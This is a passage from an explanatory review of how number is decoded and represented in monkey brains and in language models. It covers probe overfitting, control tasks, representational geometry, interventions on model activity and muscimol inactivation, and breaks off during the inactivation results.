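A decoder can also fit its training data perfectly without finding a real relationship between activity and number. Suppose two units respond to one, two and three dots with activity (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Weights of 1 and 2 give the right answers. If the labels are shuffled so that the same patterns should give 3, 1 and 2, weights of 1 and −1 with a constant of 2 also fit perfectly. A fourth pattern can distinguish the two decoders. If four dots produce (2, 1), the first decoder estimates 4 and the second estimates 3.

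Each training example gives a linear probe one equation to satisfy, and each weight is an unknown. With 26 numbers and 4,096 units, there are 26 equations and 4,097 unknowns, including the constant. Unless the patterns are redundant, a solution exists for any labels, even random ones. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a probe fitted 26 numbers perfectly in every layer of a language model, so its fit could not show which layer carried the most information.

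Brain scans have the same problem. Uluç, Velenosi and colleagues (2020), in *Parametric Representation of Tactile Numerosity in Working Memory*, asked 34 people to remember how many electrical pulses they had felt on the wrist: 7, 9, 11 or 13. For each small sphere of brain tissue, containing about 250 voxels, the researchers trained a decoder on only 12 patterns and tested it on a separate scanning run. Using a separate run is safer than setting aside random trials, because scans taken close together share slow signal changes that could help a decoder even if they are unrelated to number. The researchers could decode the remembered number from activity in the right lateral prefrontal cortex and in frontal areas involved in planning movement.

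A decoder can succeed on new recordings of the same numbers without using any order among them. If each number produces a distinctive pattern, the decoder can learn each pattern separately. This is especially easy with a language model, because "37" may be the same token in every sentence. A probe tested on new sentences with familiar numbers could then succeed even if the researcher had assigned the numbers random values.

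Researchers can close the loophole by holding out whole numbers, such as by training on 30 and 50 and testing on 40. They can also shuffle the labels. Shuffling across individual trials breaks every link between activity and number, so it shows the accuracy to expect by chance. Seidler and colleagues used this method, and in one analysis found that a decoder had to exceed 26%, not 20%, to be reliably better than chance. Shuffling across numbers, so that every 7 becomes an 11, for example, keeps the distinctive patterns and removes only their order. Uluç and colleagues did this for every possible ordering of their four numbers, since a decoder that depends on numerical order should get worse as the labels move further from that order.

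In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang turned the second kind of shuffle into a standard check for language models. In their control tasks, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised the words. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones provides little evidence of structure in the network. Simpler probes tended to be more selective.

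Untrained networks can serve as a baseline for probes, as they did for number-selective units. Random weights can preserve differences between inputs, so a probe may decode familiar numbers even from an untrained model. None of these checks removes a confound in the test materials. If negation and falsehood always occur together in a test set, a probe that detects only negation will still generalise to new statements from that set and fail on random labels.

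### Values or digits in language models

Researchers can agree that a language model contains information about numbers but disagree about how the model encodes them, as in a dispute Cacioli describes. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes and concluded that models encode a number's value on a linear scale, while Levy and Geva concluded that models encode each digit separately, on a circle. A three-digit number would then need three circles, each with the digits 0 to 9 spaced around it like the hours on a clock, so that 9 is next to 0.

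A linear probe cannot easily settle the question. The table shows how well the best linear probe would recover whole numbers up to 999 from three codes if the codes had no noise and all the numbers were equally common.

| How the network stores the number | Correlation of estimate with value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its value | 1.00 | 0 |
| In proportion to its logarithm | 0.87 | 141 |
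| As one circle for each digit | 0.80 | 174 |

The circular code has no single scale of value, but the linear probe's estimates still correlate strongly with value because the probe can read each digit roughly from one side of its circle. A probe that measures angles would recover every digit exactly from the same activity. A high correlation therefore does not identify the code, and it can occur even when the estimates are typically off by 174.

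Errors can also indicate how a system represents numbers. A system that stores a number's value should confuse 347 with nearby numbers such as 345, while one that stores its digits might confuse it with 847. Levy and Geva reported that models' wrong answers often looked like digit errors.

Cacioli argues that some of these conflicting findings are compatible, because a logarithmic scale is nearly straight over short ranges, so linear probes can succeed on it. Cacioli also found digit structure in the models, though it explained less of the overall pattern than magnitude did. A network with thousands of dimensions can represent both. According to Cacioli, Veselovsky and colleagues found that models' representations mix numerical distance with the number of characters that must change to turn one number into another. For example, 199 is one change from 299 but three from 200. Holding out 47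 would not remove this cue if the training set included 46 and 48, since all three start with 4.

### Information that is present but unused

In 2019, Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticised a common inference that they called the decoder's dictum. The dictum holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argued that a decoder may use information that the brain cannot. Researchers train the decoder using the right answers, and it can combine measurements from anywhere in the recorded area. The next brain area may not receive those signals, or may combine them differently.

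One response is to test whether decoded information predicts behaviour, as Grootswagers and colleagues did with visual categories in 2018. If people use the same information as the decoder, an image should be easier to categorise when its activity pattern lies farther from the decoder's boundary. The researchers could decode category from many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicted how people categorised images, according to the summary in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

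The number neurons that Viswanathan and Nieder found in monkeys trained only on colour are a similar case, because the monkeys did no better than chance at matching by number. The signal may have become useful once they learned that task, so information can be present before an animal uses it.

Two studies from 2021 found the same gap between what models encode and what they use, in language models that are now several generations old. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encoded linguistic properties even when their training task did not require them. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered to a model's behaviour. Cacioli found a similar mismatch in two newer models. Their activations arranged durations and distances in order of size, yet both models did no better than chance when comparing them.

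Two brain areas that contain the same information may still affect behaviour differently. Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2026), in *Information formatting in neuronal populations predicts differential functional contributions to behavior*, recorded from a visual motion area and the prefrontal cortex while monkeys judged moving dots for a reward. The areas held the same signals in different formats, and stimulating them changed the monkeys' choices in different ways. Two equally accurate decoders, one for each area, would not have revealed this difference.

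### Activity when the animal is wrong

Error trials provide a stronger test than decoding alone, but a weaker one than intervention. If a monkey sees four dots on two trials but answers correctly on only one, the number shown cannot explain a difference in neural activity between the two trials. If the activity on the error trial shifts towards the monkey's wrong answer, it is at least related to the decision.

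Seidler and colleagues found such a shift in VIP. On error trials, cells responded to their preferred number at 79% of the level seen on correct trials. Activity also tended to follow the number of movements the monkey went on to make. When the cue was one below a cell's preferred number, the cell fired at about 70% of its maximum average rate if the monkey responded correctly, and at about 102% if the monkey made the preferred number of movements instead. When the cue was one above the preferred number, the difference was smaller (78% against 86%) and not statistically significant. Both comparisons used only 17 cells.

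A decoder trained on correct trials was right on 56.4% of other correct trials and 44.1% of error trials. The signal was weaker on error trials, but accuracy was still well above the 20% expected from guessing, so some mistakes may have arisen elsewhere, or later, while the monkey was carrying out the movements. The size of the drop is more informative than the p-value of about 10⁻¹³⁰ that Seidler and colleagues report for it, because their calculation treats 1,000 resamplings of the same recordings as separate observations. More resampling would lower the p-value without adding any data.

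Another decoder used activity during the wait to predict whether the monkey would make the right number of movements, one too many or one too few. It was right on 55%, 55% and 47% of these trials, respectively, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were rare when the cued number was one and common when it was five, so a test like this needs the same mix of cued numbers in each group. Otherwise, a decoder could predict errors just by detecting large numbers.

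An earlier paper, *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, reports a similar effect for learned symbols. It describes cells that responded alike to a number of dots and to the sign that monkeys had learned for it. In 153 of these cells, the match between the two responses was weaker when the monkeys chose the wrong number for a sign. Activity before the sign appeared showed no such change.

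Having fewer error trials could produce part of that effect, because averages over few trials are noisy and noise lowers a correlation even if the cell has not changed. The period before the sign does not rule this out, because there was no number signal then for noise to weaken. A fair comparison uses the same number of correct and error trials.

*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* made that adjustment in a test of spatial memory. The researchers examined cells that respond to particular combinations of task features, which seemed to be linked to good performance, and found no drop in this selectivity on error trials. In the prefrontal cortex, the statistic for these combinations averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. But noise alone would produce a value of roughly 1, so the matched data may have contained too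 little signal to show a drop.

The number signal can also drop on error trials because the monkey is tired or looks away, which may weaken its neural responses to colour and position too. To show that an error involves the number signal in particular, researchers need to check that the other signals remain intact.

Tobias Machts and Andreas Nieder studied communication between brain areas in a 2026 *Cell Reports* paper, *Coordinated parieto-frontal neuronal communication is critical for abstract quantity judgments*. According to Neurobriefs' *When Your Brain's Counting Neurons Ghost Each Other, Math Gets Hard* (2026), they recorded from VIP and the prefrontal cortex while monkeys judged the number of dots. On correct trials, activity in the two areas remained correlated, and signals seemed to pass forward from VIP after the dots appeared. On error trials, both were weaker, and the correlation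 briefly broke down late in the memory period.

A related University of Tübingen dissertation, *Neural Dynamics of Numerical Cognition* (2026), explains how to measure such coupling between brain areas. Canonical correlation analysis finds one weighted sum of activity in each area, with weights chosen to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Repeating the analysis with a time delay shows whether activity in one area tends to come before matching activity in the other. The dissertation reports that signals flowed mainly from parietal to prefrontal cortex while the monkeys viewed the dots, and more evenly in both directions while they remembered the number.

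Neither account describes manipulating the coupling, so the recordings can't support the word "critical" in the title. Number-selective cells drove the sustained correlation, and a weaker number signal in both areas would reduce it even if the connection between them worked normally. If a third area sent signals to VIP slightly earlier than to the prefrontal cortex, the delay could also look like forward communication. To show that the coupling is critical, researchers would have to disrupt it while leaving the number signal in VIP intact, and find that the monkeys made more mistakes.

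## The geometry of number in neural populations

High decoding accuracy shows that activity contains information about number, but not how the activity patterns for different numbers relate to each other. To describe these relations, researchers treat each cell's firing rate as one coordinate, so the activity of 100 cells at one moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space. Repeated trials with the same number form a cloud of points. The distances among the points, called the representational geometry, determine which distinctions a linear decoder can make and whether a decoder trained on some displays will work on others.

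### Why populations and not single cells

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of features, such as a particular object during a particular kind of task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. The usual test for number neurons excludes these cells if their response to number also depends on the type of display.

Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues showed in 2013 how much information these cells can carry. They reanalysed recordings from 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember two different objects shown one after the other. The monkeys later had to recognise the sequence in some blocks of trials and recall it in others. With four possible objects, this made 24 conditions (4 first objects × 3 second objects × 2 tasks).

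The researchers then removed ordinary selectivity from the data by adding noise to each cell's responses until its average was the same for both kinds of task, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still identify the task. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkeys had more to remember.

For example, suppose a cell fires 12, 12 and 6 times a second for three objects in one task, and 8, 8 and 14 times for the same objects in the other. Its average is 10 in both tasks, so a standard test would show no effect of task. Yet guessing the first task whenever the cell fires more than 10 times a second is right in four of the six conditions. With several such cells, each condition can have its own pattern of firing, and a decoder can identify the task from the pattern.

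Rigotti and colleagues also counted how many ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear decoder could reproduce. The base-2 logarithm of this count estimates the number of dimensions the activity occupies. The estimate reached its maximum of 24, but only after the researchers added artificial cells modelled on the recorded ones. Simulated cells that each responded to a single feature gave fewer than eight dimensions. The estimate fell when monkeys made mistakes, even though the objects were as easy to decode as on correct trials. The spatial memory study described earlier found no drop in mixed selectivity on error trials, so the link with performance may depend on the task.

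### Distances between numbers

A representational dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between every pair of activity patterns. If rᵢ is the average pattern for number i, one common measure is the straight-line distance:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖

Researchers compare this table with the distances that a theory predicts. If activity follows number on a linear scale, the distance should be proportional to |i − j|. On a logarithmic scale, it should be proportional to |log i − log j|. The two theories predict these distances for the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8:

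| Pair | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 8 | 7 | 3 |

The usual score is a rank correlation, which checks whether the pairs fall in the same order of distance. The two columns above have a rank correlation of 0.77, so perfectly logarithmic activity would still appear to fit the linear theory quite well. A high score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of rival theories, including those based on area or density.

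The distances are also not independent, because an unusual response to one of the 26 numbers affects 25 of the 325 pairs. Researchers can account for this with a Mantel test, which shuffles the number labels many times and checks how often the shuffled tables fit as well as the real one.

The distances between population responses do not determine what individual cells respond to. In the earlier pair of units, one responded to number plus dot size and the other to number minus dot size. Rotating and shrinking this pair's responses gives a pair in which one unit responds to number and the other to size, so the distances in both pairs have the same proportions. A test of single cells would find a number neuron only in the second pair.

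Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that this loss can matter. Place cells in a rat's brain fire at one location, while grid cells fire at many regularly spaced locations, and the two seem to serve different purposes. Yet their activity looks very similar when researchers reduce it to a few dimensions.

### Dimensions and the arch

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions in which activity varies most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, a common measure of effective dimension is:

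effective dimension = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

Two directions with equal variance give a value of 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

A single variable can trace a curve through several dimensions, so each dimension is not necessarily a separate variable. For example, a road on a map needs two coordinates, although one distance gives any position along it. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, point out that principal component analysis finds the flat space that contains such a curve or surface, not the curve or surface itself. Neuroscientists call these shapes manifolds, often loosely, since real data are usually noisy clouds around them.

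Ordinary number tuning is enough to produce a curve. Suppose one dot activates cells A and B, two dots activate B and C, and three dots activate C and D, always at a strength of 1. The patterns for one and two differ in two cells, so they are √2, or about 1.41, apart, and so are the patterns for two and three. The patterns for one and three differ in all four cells, so they are 2 apart. If the three patterns lay on a straight line, that last distance would be the sum of the other two, about 2.83. It is shorter, so the patterns form a triangle, for example with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

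The horizontal axis puts the numbers in order, and the vertical axis separates the middle number from the two ends. The effective dimension is 1.6, although only number varied. The points bend because the distance between two numbers stops growing once they activate entirely different cells. With more numbers, the points form an arch. If the numbers are evenly spaced on the brain's scale and x runs from 0 to 1 across their range, the first two axes are roughly cos(πx) and cos(2πx). Since cos(2πx) = 2cos²(πx) − 1, the second axis can be calculated from the first and adds no new variable.

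Multidimensional scaling, which draws a map that preserves a table of distances as closely as possible, shows the same arch. Researchers can easily misread the second axis as "distance from the middle of the range". Mistry and colleagues may have done this with their trained network when they interpreted the axes as absolute magnitude and as magnitude relative to reference points such as the midpoint. A real second variable should be able to change while number stays the same. Five is in the middle of the range from 1 to 9 but near the bottom of the range from 1 to 20, so a code for relative position should respond differently to five dots in the two ranges.

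### Separating clouds and generalising between conditions

Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear decoder can separate whole clouds of activity. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) describes it as the ease of dividing a set of manifolds into two random groups with a flat boundary. In a simplified form:

capacity = P / n*

Capacity is P/n*, where P is the number of clouds and n* is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can usually separate them. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes capacity as how tightly the clouds can be packed. If the clouds for 16 numbers need at least 8 dimensions to be separable, the capacity is 2, but if the clouds are larger and need 16 dimensions, it falls to 1.

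A cloud for "eight dots" would include responses to eight dots of different sizes and spacings. Capacity rises if these variations have less effect on the activity. However, as Chung and Abbott note, small clouds that extend in many directions can have the same capacity as larger clouds that extend in few. Capacity also depends on all possible groupings, including arbitrary ones such as {1, 4, 6} against {2, 3, 5}. High capacity shows that a decoder can tell the numbers apart, but not that the activity places them in numerical order.

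Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, proposed a stricter test of how neural responses are arranged. They train a decoder to decode a variable in some conditions and test it in others. If it succeeds, they call the variable abstract. The earlier studies that trained a decoder on one type of dot display and tested it on another used the same principle.

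Suppose images contain few or many dots, the dots are either small or large, and each of the four combinations activates a different cell. A decoder trained on all four combinations can identify number perfectly by adding the activity of the two "many" cells and subtracting that of the two "few" cells. A decoder trained only on small dots learns nothing about the cells for large dots, so it performs at chance on them. If one cell instead responds to number and another to size, a decoder trained on small dots also works on large ones.

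Bernardi and colleagues also measure this difference directly. For each dot size, they would draw an arrow from the pattern for "few" to the pattern for "many" and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

cos θ = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

The result is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With more conditions, the parallelism score is the average cosine over all pairs of arrows, using the matching of conditions that gives the highest average. Parallel arrows usually help a decoder generalise, but noise or a smaller gap between the test conditions can still cause errors.

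The researchers applied the test to 1,378 cells in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses changed without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which of two rule sets applied. There are 35 ways to split the eight combinations of image and rule set into two groups of four, and a decoder could recover nearly all of them.

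Far fewer groupings were abstract. Shortly after the image appeared, a decoder could identify the current rules from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but a decoder trained on three conditions from each rule set performed at chance on the fourth. Just before the image appeared, decoding from the anterior cingulate cortex was similarly accurate, and accuracy on the unseen conditions was also high, at about 0.8.

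To check the method, Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were larger than 4. A decoder could recover all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two splits that the network had learned to report passed the abstraction test. This is good evidence that the test can distinguish variables that training has organised from those that can merely be decoded.

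The evidence that abstraction affects behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made mistakes, the abstraction score for the rules fell by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05 in the same areas, but these estimates were much more uncertain and the drops were not significant. The data therefore do not show that abstraction fell more than decoding accuracy when the monkeys made mistakes.

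Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*. They recorded from people chasing virtual prey and found cells with mixed responses to the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to the direction of gaze.

### Number and decision in monkeys

The same methods can track representations of number through a decision. Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, showed two monkeys two displays in sequence, each with 1, 3 or 9 dots. After a delay, a coloured square indicated how to report whether the numbers matched. Red meant releasing a bar if the numbers differed, and blue meant releasing it if they were the same. The monkey could decide whether the numbers matched before the square appeared, but it could not plan its movement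 until then.

A decoder using recordings from 691 prefrontal cells could identify each number mainly while its display was visible. Towards the end of the second display, it could also distinguish "same" from "different" with almost perfect accuracy. It could not distinguish the standard displays from those that controlled total area and density, so those properties are unlikely to explain the number signal.

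To follow the change, Viswanathan and colleagues reduced the population's activity to three dimensions and drew a triangle between the points for 1, 3 and 9, once for "same" trials and once for "different" trials. The size of the triangle measures how strongly the activity separates the numbers. The triangles were largest while the monkeys saw the dots. During the delays, the triangles shrank and the "same" and "different" triangles moved apart, which means the activity separated the numbers less and the decisions more.

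A small triangle does not prove that the number signal has disappeared. The triangle for the first number was also at its baseline size during the first delay, when the monkeys had to remember that number. The information may have been in a weaker signal, in other directions of activity or in another part of the brain.

The decision signal passed a test of abstraction, in that a decoder trained to tell "same" from "different" on trials with two of the three numbers also worked on trials that included the remaining one. In a similar test for number, a decoder trained on the first number in the sequence did not work reliably on the second, or vice versa, although many individual cells preferred the same number both times. The population seems to have combined each number with its position in the sequence, which would help the monkey keep the two numbers apart.

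It is less clear that the later signal represents the monkeys' decision. They were right on about 90% of trials, so their decision is hard to distinguish from whether the displays actually matched. A cell that responded less to a repeated number would also produce a same-or-different signal that generalised to new numbers. Trials the monkeys got wrong could separate these explanations.

The study did not find a separate pattern of activity for action, although its title includes the word. The decoder could not predict whether the monkey would hold or release the bar. The analysis ended 0.2 seconds after the coloured square appeared, while the monkeys typically took 0.26 to 0.35 seconds to respond, so it may have ended too early to find such a pattern.

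### Logarithmic distances in language models

Cacioli asked whether the geometry of number inside a language model predicts what the model can do. The two main models were versions of Llama and Mistral trained to follow instructions, and Cacioli later added Qwen. All three have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

Cacioli recorded each model's activity for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaged it over five sentences and calculated the distances between the averages. In both main models, a logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one in all 16 layers tested, the second half of each network. The same was true of 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. In Llama's best layers for number, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distances and 0.51 to 0.69 with linear ones. The logarithmic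 scale also fitted better in Qwen, though the fit was weaker than in Llama.

One possible reason is that small numbers are more common in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number n fell roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.77. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited capacity should distinguish common values more finely, which in this case would produce a nearly logarithmic scale. Cacioli notes that this evidence is only correlational, because the study did not train models on text with different number frequencies.

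The study was less suited to finding codes that repeat, such as the digit circles described earlier. Cacioli planned to look for repeating patterns only if the simpler scales fitted badly, and they did not fit badly. The choice of numbers would also have hidden such patterns. The number 15 is the only one of the study's 17 numbers from 10 upwards that is not a multiple of ten, so a signal that repeats every ten numbers would be the same for the other 16.

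The models differed more in behaviour than in geometry. Cacioli asked them to compare quantities in words, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Better predictor of accuracy | ratio | absolute difference | ratio |
| Estimated Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Of the two main models, only Llama had a Weber fraction in the human range. But the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36), and Llama's accuracy does not look very human, because it changed too little with the ratio between the quantities. It rose from 75% when one quantity was 5% larger than the other to 89% when it was three times as large, whereas the linear formula given earlier predicts a rise from 57% to over 99% for an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20.

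Mistral also did no better than chance when asked in the same format to compare numerals such as 47 and 83, and Cacioli concluded that the model lacked a working link between its number representation and its answers. But both main models compared numerals with at least 97% accuracy in the prompts that Cacioli first used for the intervention experiment. Mistral's failure therefore more likely reflects how the question was asked than a missing ability.

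The models' failure to compare durations and lengths has a similar problem. The questions mixed units, and the models' activity for "120 seconds" was more similar to their activity for other amounts in seconds than to their activity for "2 minutes". A model could therefore have failed because it did not convert the units. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not.

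The strongest evidence that geometry does not always match function comes from experiments that change the activity. Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number, which gave a "magnitude direction" in each layer. If the model uses this direction, shifting activity along it should change the model's comparisons. As a control, Cacioli also shifted activity along ten random directions.

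| Model and layer | Fit to logarithmic distances | Average change in answer probability | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | weaker | 0.028 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | strongest | 0.001 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | weaker | 0.011 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | strongest | 0.001 | 2.3 times |

In Llama, the direction mattered in an early layer, where the logarithmic geometry was weaker, but hardly at all in the late layer where the geometry was strongest. An auditor who chose the layer with the clearest geometry would have chosen the wrong one. The contrast is less clear in Mistral, where the effect in the late layer was very small but still more than twice that of random directions. Cacioli gives two values for the effect in Llama's late layer, 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text, and the larger value would make the difference between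 the layers smaller.

Even the early effect in Llama changed the answer probability by less than three percentage points. The magnitude direction is uncertain because many sets of weights would fit the 26 numbers perfectly, although Cacioli checked that it agreed with the main direction of variation among the numbers. The intervention was also linear, so it could miss a late layer that uses magnitude along a curve or through several directions together. The model may also already have made the comparison by layer 23, in which case changing the number there would come too late.

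### Curves that a model uses

Two other studies found curved number codes and tied them more closely to a computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activity for a number a with one straight line and four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

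A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The circle with T = 10 is like the digit circle described earlier. To add 7 and 8, the model could move 7 steps around it and then 8 more, ending at 5, the last digit of 15. The line and the circle with T = 100 give the approximate size of the answer.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the model's activity for a number with the activity that the helix predicted, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. They compared the helix with other descriptions of the same activity:

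| What the researchers inserted | Strongest effect on addition | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activity | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Nine-term polynomial | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix and the polynomial each have nine terms, so flexibility alone does not explain why the helix did better. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The polynomial's poor result suggests that exact addition needs the repeating digits as well as a smooth scale of magnitude.

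The helix does not fully describe how these models represent number. The principal components had a larger effect than the helix when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0. The best description of a representation can therefore depend on the task.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity that a model has to work out for itself, the number of characters so far in a line of text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku can predict where each line will end in text with a fixed maximum line width. To do this, it must keep track of the character count, although it receives tokens of varying length.

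When the researchers averaged the model's activity for each character count from 1 to 150, the points formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. A linear probe still recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. The researchers also found ten features, or recurring directions of activity, that each responded to a range of counts. The ranges widened as the counts grew, much as the tuning curves of number neurons do.

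The extra dimensions are useful for comparing numbers, although they do not represent extra variables. Suppose the model compares the current count i with the line width k by taking the dot product of their codes. If the codes are points on a straight line, the product i × k grows with i and has no peak near the end of the line of text. If the codes are instead angles on a circle, their product is cos(θₖ − θᵢ), which is greatest when the angles match. Rotating one code by δ gives cos(θₖ − θᵢ − δ), which is greatest when the width exceeds the count by an amount set by δ.

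Gurnee and colleagues found that some attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model, perform this kind of rotation. The similarity between the codes for count and width never exceeded about 0.25 before the rotation, but was close to 1 afterward when the count was slightly below the width. The size of this gap differed across several heads, so together they could estimate how many characters remained.

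The researchers then changed the curve to see whether the model relied on it. Removing the dimensions that contained it had a large effect only when the next token should have been a line break. A more precise test used a line with 42 characters and a limit of 50, where the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers replaced the activity for 42 with the average activity for other counts, and changing just six dimensions was enough to shift the model's prediction of a line break accordingly. This test used a single passage, but its result agrees with the effect of removing the curve and with the rotation found in the attention heads.

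The contrast with Cacioli's late layers may be partly due to how the researchers changed the activity. Gurnee and colleagues moved it from one point on the curve to another, to a pattern the model might produce itself, while Cacioli moved it along a straight line. If numbers lie on a curve, a straight shift can take the activity off that curve, and the model may then respond weakly even if it uses the curve to compare numbers.

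## Lesions and inactivation in brains

Recordings can show that activity accompanies a judgement of number, but not that the judgement depends on it. To test that, researchers remove the activity and see what the animal can no longer do. A lesion permanently destroys tissue, while inactivation silences it for a few hours. Inactivation is usually done with muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter and stops nearby neurons from firing.

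### Single and double dissociation

Suppose that injecting muscimol into a parietal area lowers a monkey's accuracy at comparing numbers from 85% to 75%. The drug may have impaired its number sense, but it may also have blurred its vision, slowed its eye movements or reduced its motivation to work for juice. A control task with similar displays and the same response can separate these explanations. If the monkey compares colours as well as before, the result is a single dissociation, and poor vision and low motivation are unlikely causes because they would have affected both tasks.

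The two tasks must also be about equally hard. Suppose the drug weakens every signal in the brain by 30% relative to its noise. By the bell-curve formula used earlier, a monkey that was right 80% of the time on the number task would drop to 72%. On an easier colour task, where the same monkey was right 99.9% of the time, it would drop only to 98.5%. The drug would seem to impair number specifically, although it weakened both signals equally.

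A double dissociation addresses the concern that an intervention impaired number judgements and spared colour judgements only because number is the harder task. It requires a second intervention, usually in another brain area, that impairs colour judgements and spares number. If number were harder, a general loss could not impair colour judgements while leaving number judgements intact.

The control task also determines which confounds the experiment can exclude. A colour task can rule out blurred vision, but it can't rule out that the monkey was comparing total dot area, because silencing cells that measure area would not affect its colour judgements. Ruling out area requires a control task in which the monkey judges area.

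### Brain damage and magnetic stimulation in people

The first evidence about where the brain handles number came from patients with acalculia, a loss of the ability to calculate after brain damage. Nieder and Dehaene (2009) cite early cases with damage near the junction of the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes, and others with damage in the frontal lobe. DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017, *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*) note that acalculia usually occurs as part of Gerstmann's syndrome, in which patients may also confuse left and right or fail to recognise their own fingers. A few cases of "pure" acalculia exist. Problems with quantity, which are linked to damage in the intraparietal sulcus, can also occur separately from problems with memorised arithmetic facts.

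These cases are good evidence that calculation can fail separately from other abilities, but weaker evidence about number sense, because a patient who cannot subtract 7 from 15 may still be able to tell which of two flocks is larger.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation briefly disturbs a healthy brain by using a coil held against the head to induce electric currents in the cortex beneath it. DeWind and colleagues cite studies in which stimulation over parietal areas impaired arithmetic, but these did not test whether the effect was specific to arithmetic. In other studies, stimulation affected judgements of line length, size and shape as well as number. Some researchers report dissociations, for example between number and duration, but the overall pattern is at least as consistent with a region that handles many kinds of magnitude as with one devoted to number.

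### Silencing VIP and LIP in monkeys

DeWind and colleagues ran a more direct test in VIP and LIP, the two parietal areas where earlier recordings had found number neurons. They trained two monkeys on a number task and a colour task and mixed the trials together.

In both tasks, the monkey looked at a mark in the centre of a screen while two groups of dots appeared, one in the upper half and one in the lower half. The dots stayed for 70 milliseconds for one monkey and 300 for the other. After a further 400 milliseconds, the mark disappeared, and the monkey chose a group by looking towards it. In the number task, each group mixed red dots with green or blue ones, and the monkey had to choose the group with more red dots. In the colour task, the dots in each group were all one colour, and the monkey had to choose the redder group.

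Each monkey had 15 or 16 sessions for each area, with at least 2,300 trials per session. On some days the researchers injected muscimol at three points about 2 mm apart, and on others they injected saline, which has no effect on neurons. They ordered the days so that gradual improvement would affect both conditions equally.

The researchers injected only one side of the brain. Each side mainly processes the opposite half of the visual field, so they looked for the largest effects when both groups of dots appeared in that half. The effects were strongest there in the second half of a session:

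| | Saline | Muscimol |
|---|---|---|
| **VIP:** accuracy, both tasks | 84% | 84% |
| VIP: response time | 59 ms | 68 ms |
| VIP: colour accuracy minus number accuracy | 3 points | 4 points |
| **LIP:** accuracy, both tasks | 86% | 81% |
| LIP: response time | 52 ms | 80 ms |
| LIP: colour accuracy minus number accuracy | 5 points | 1 point |

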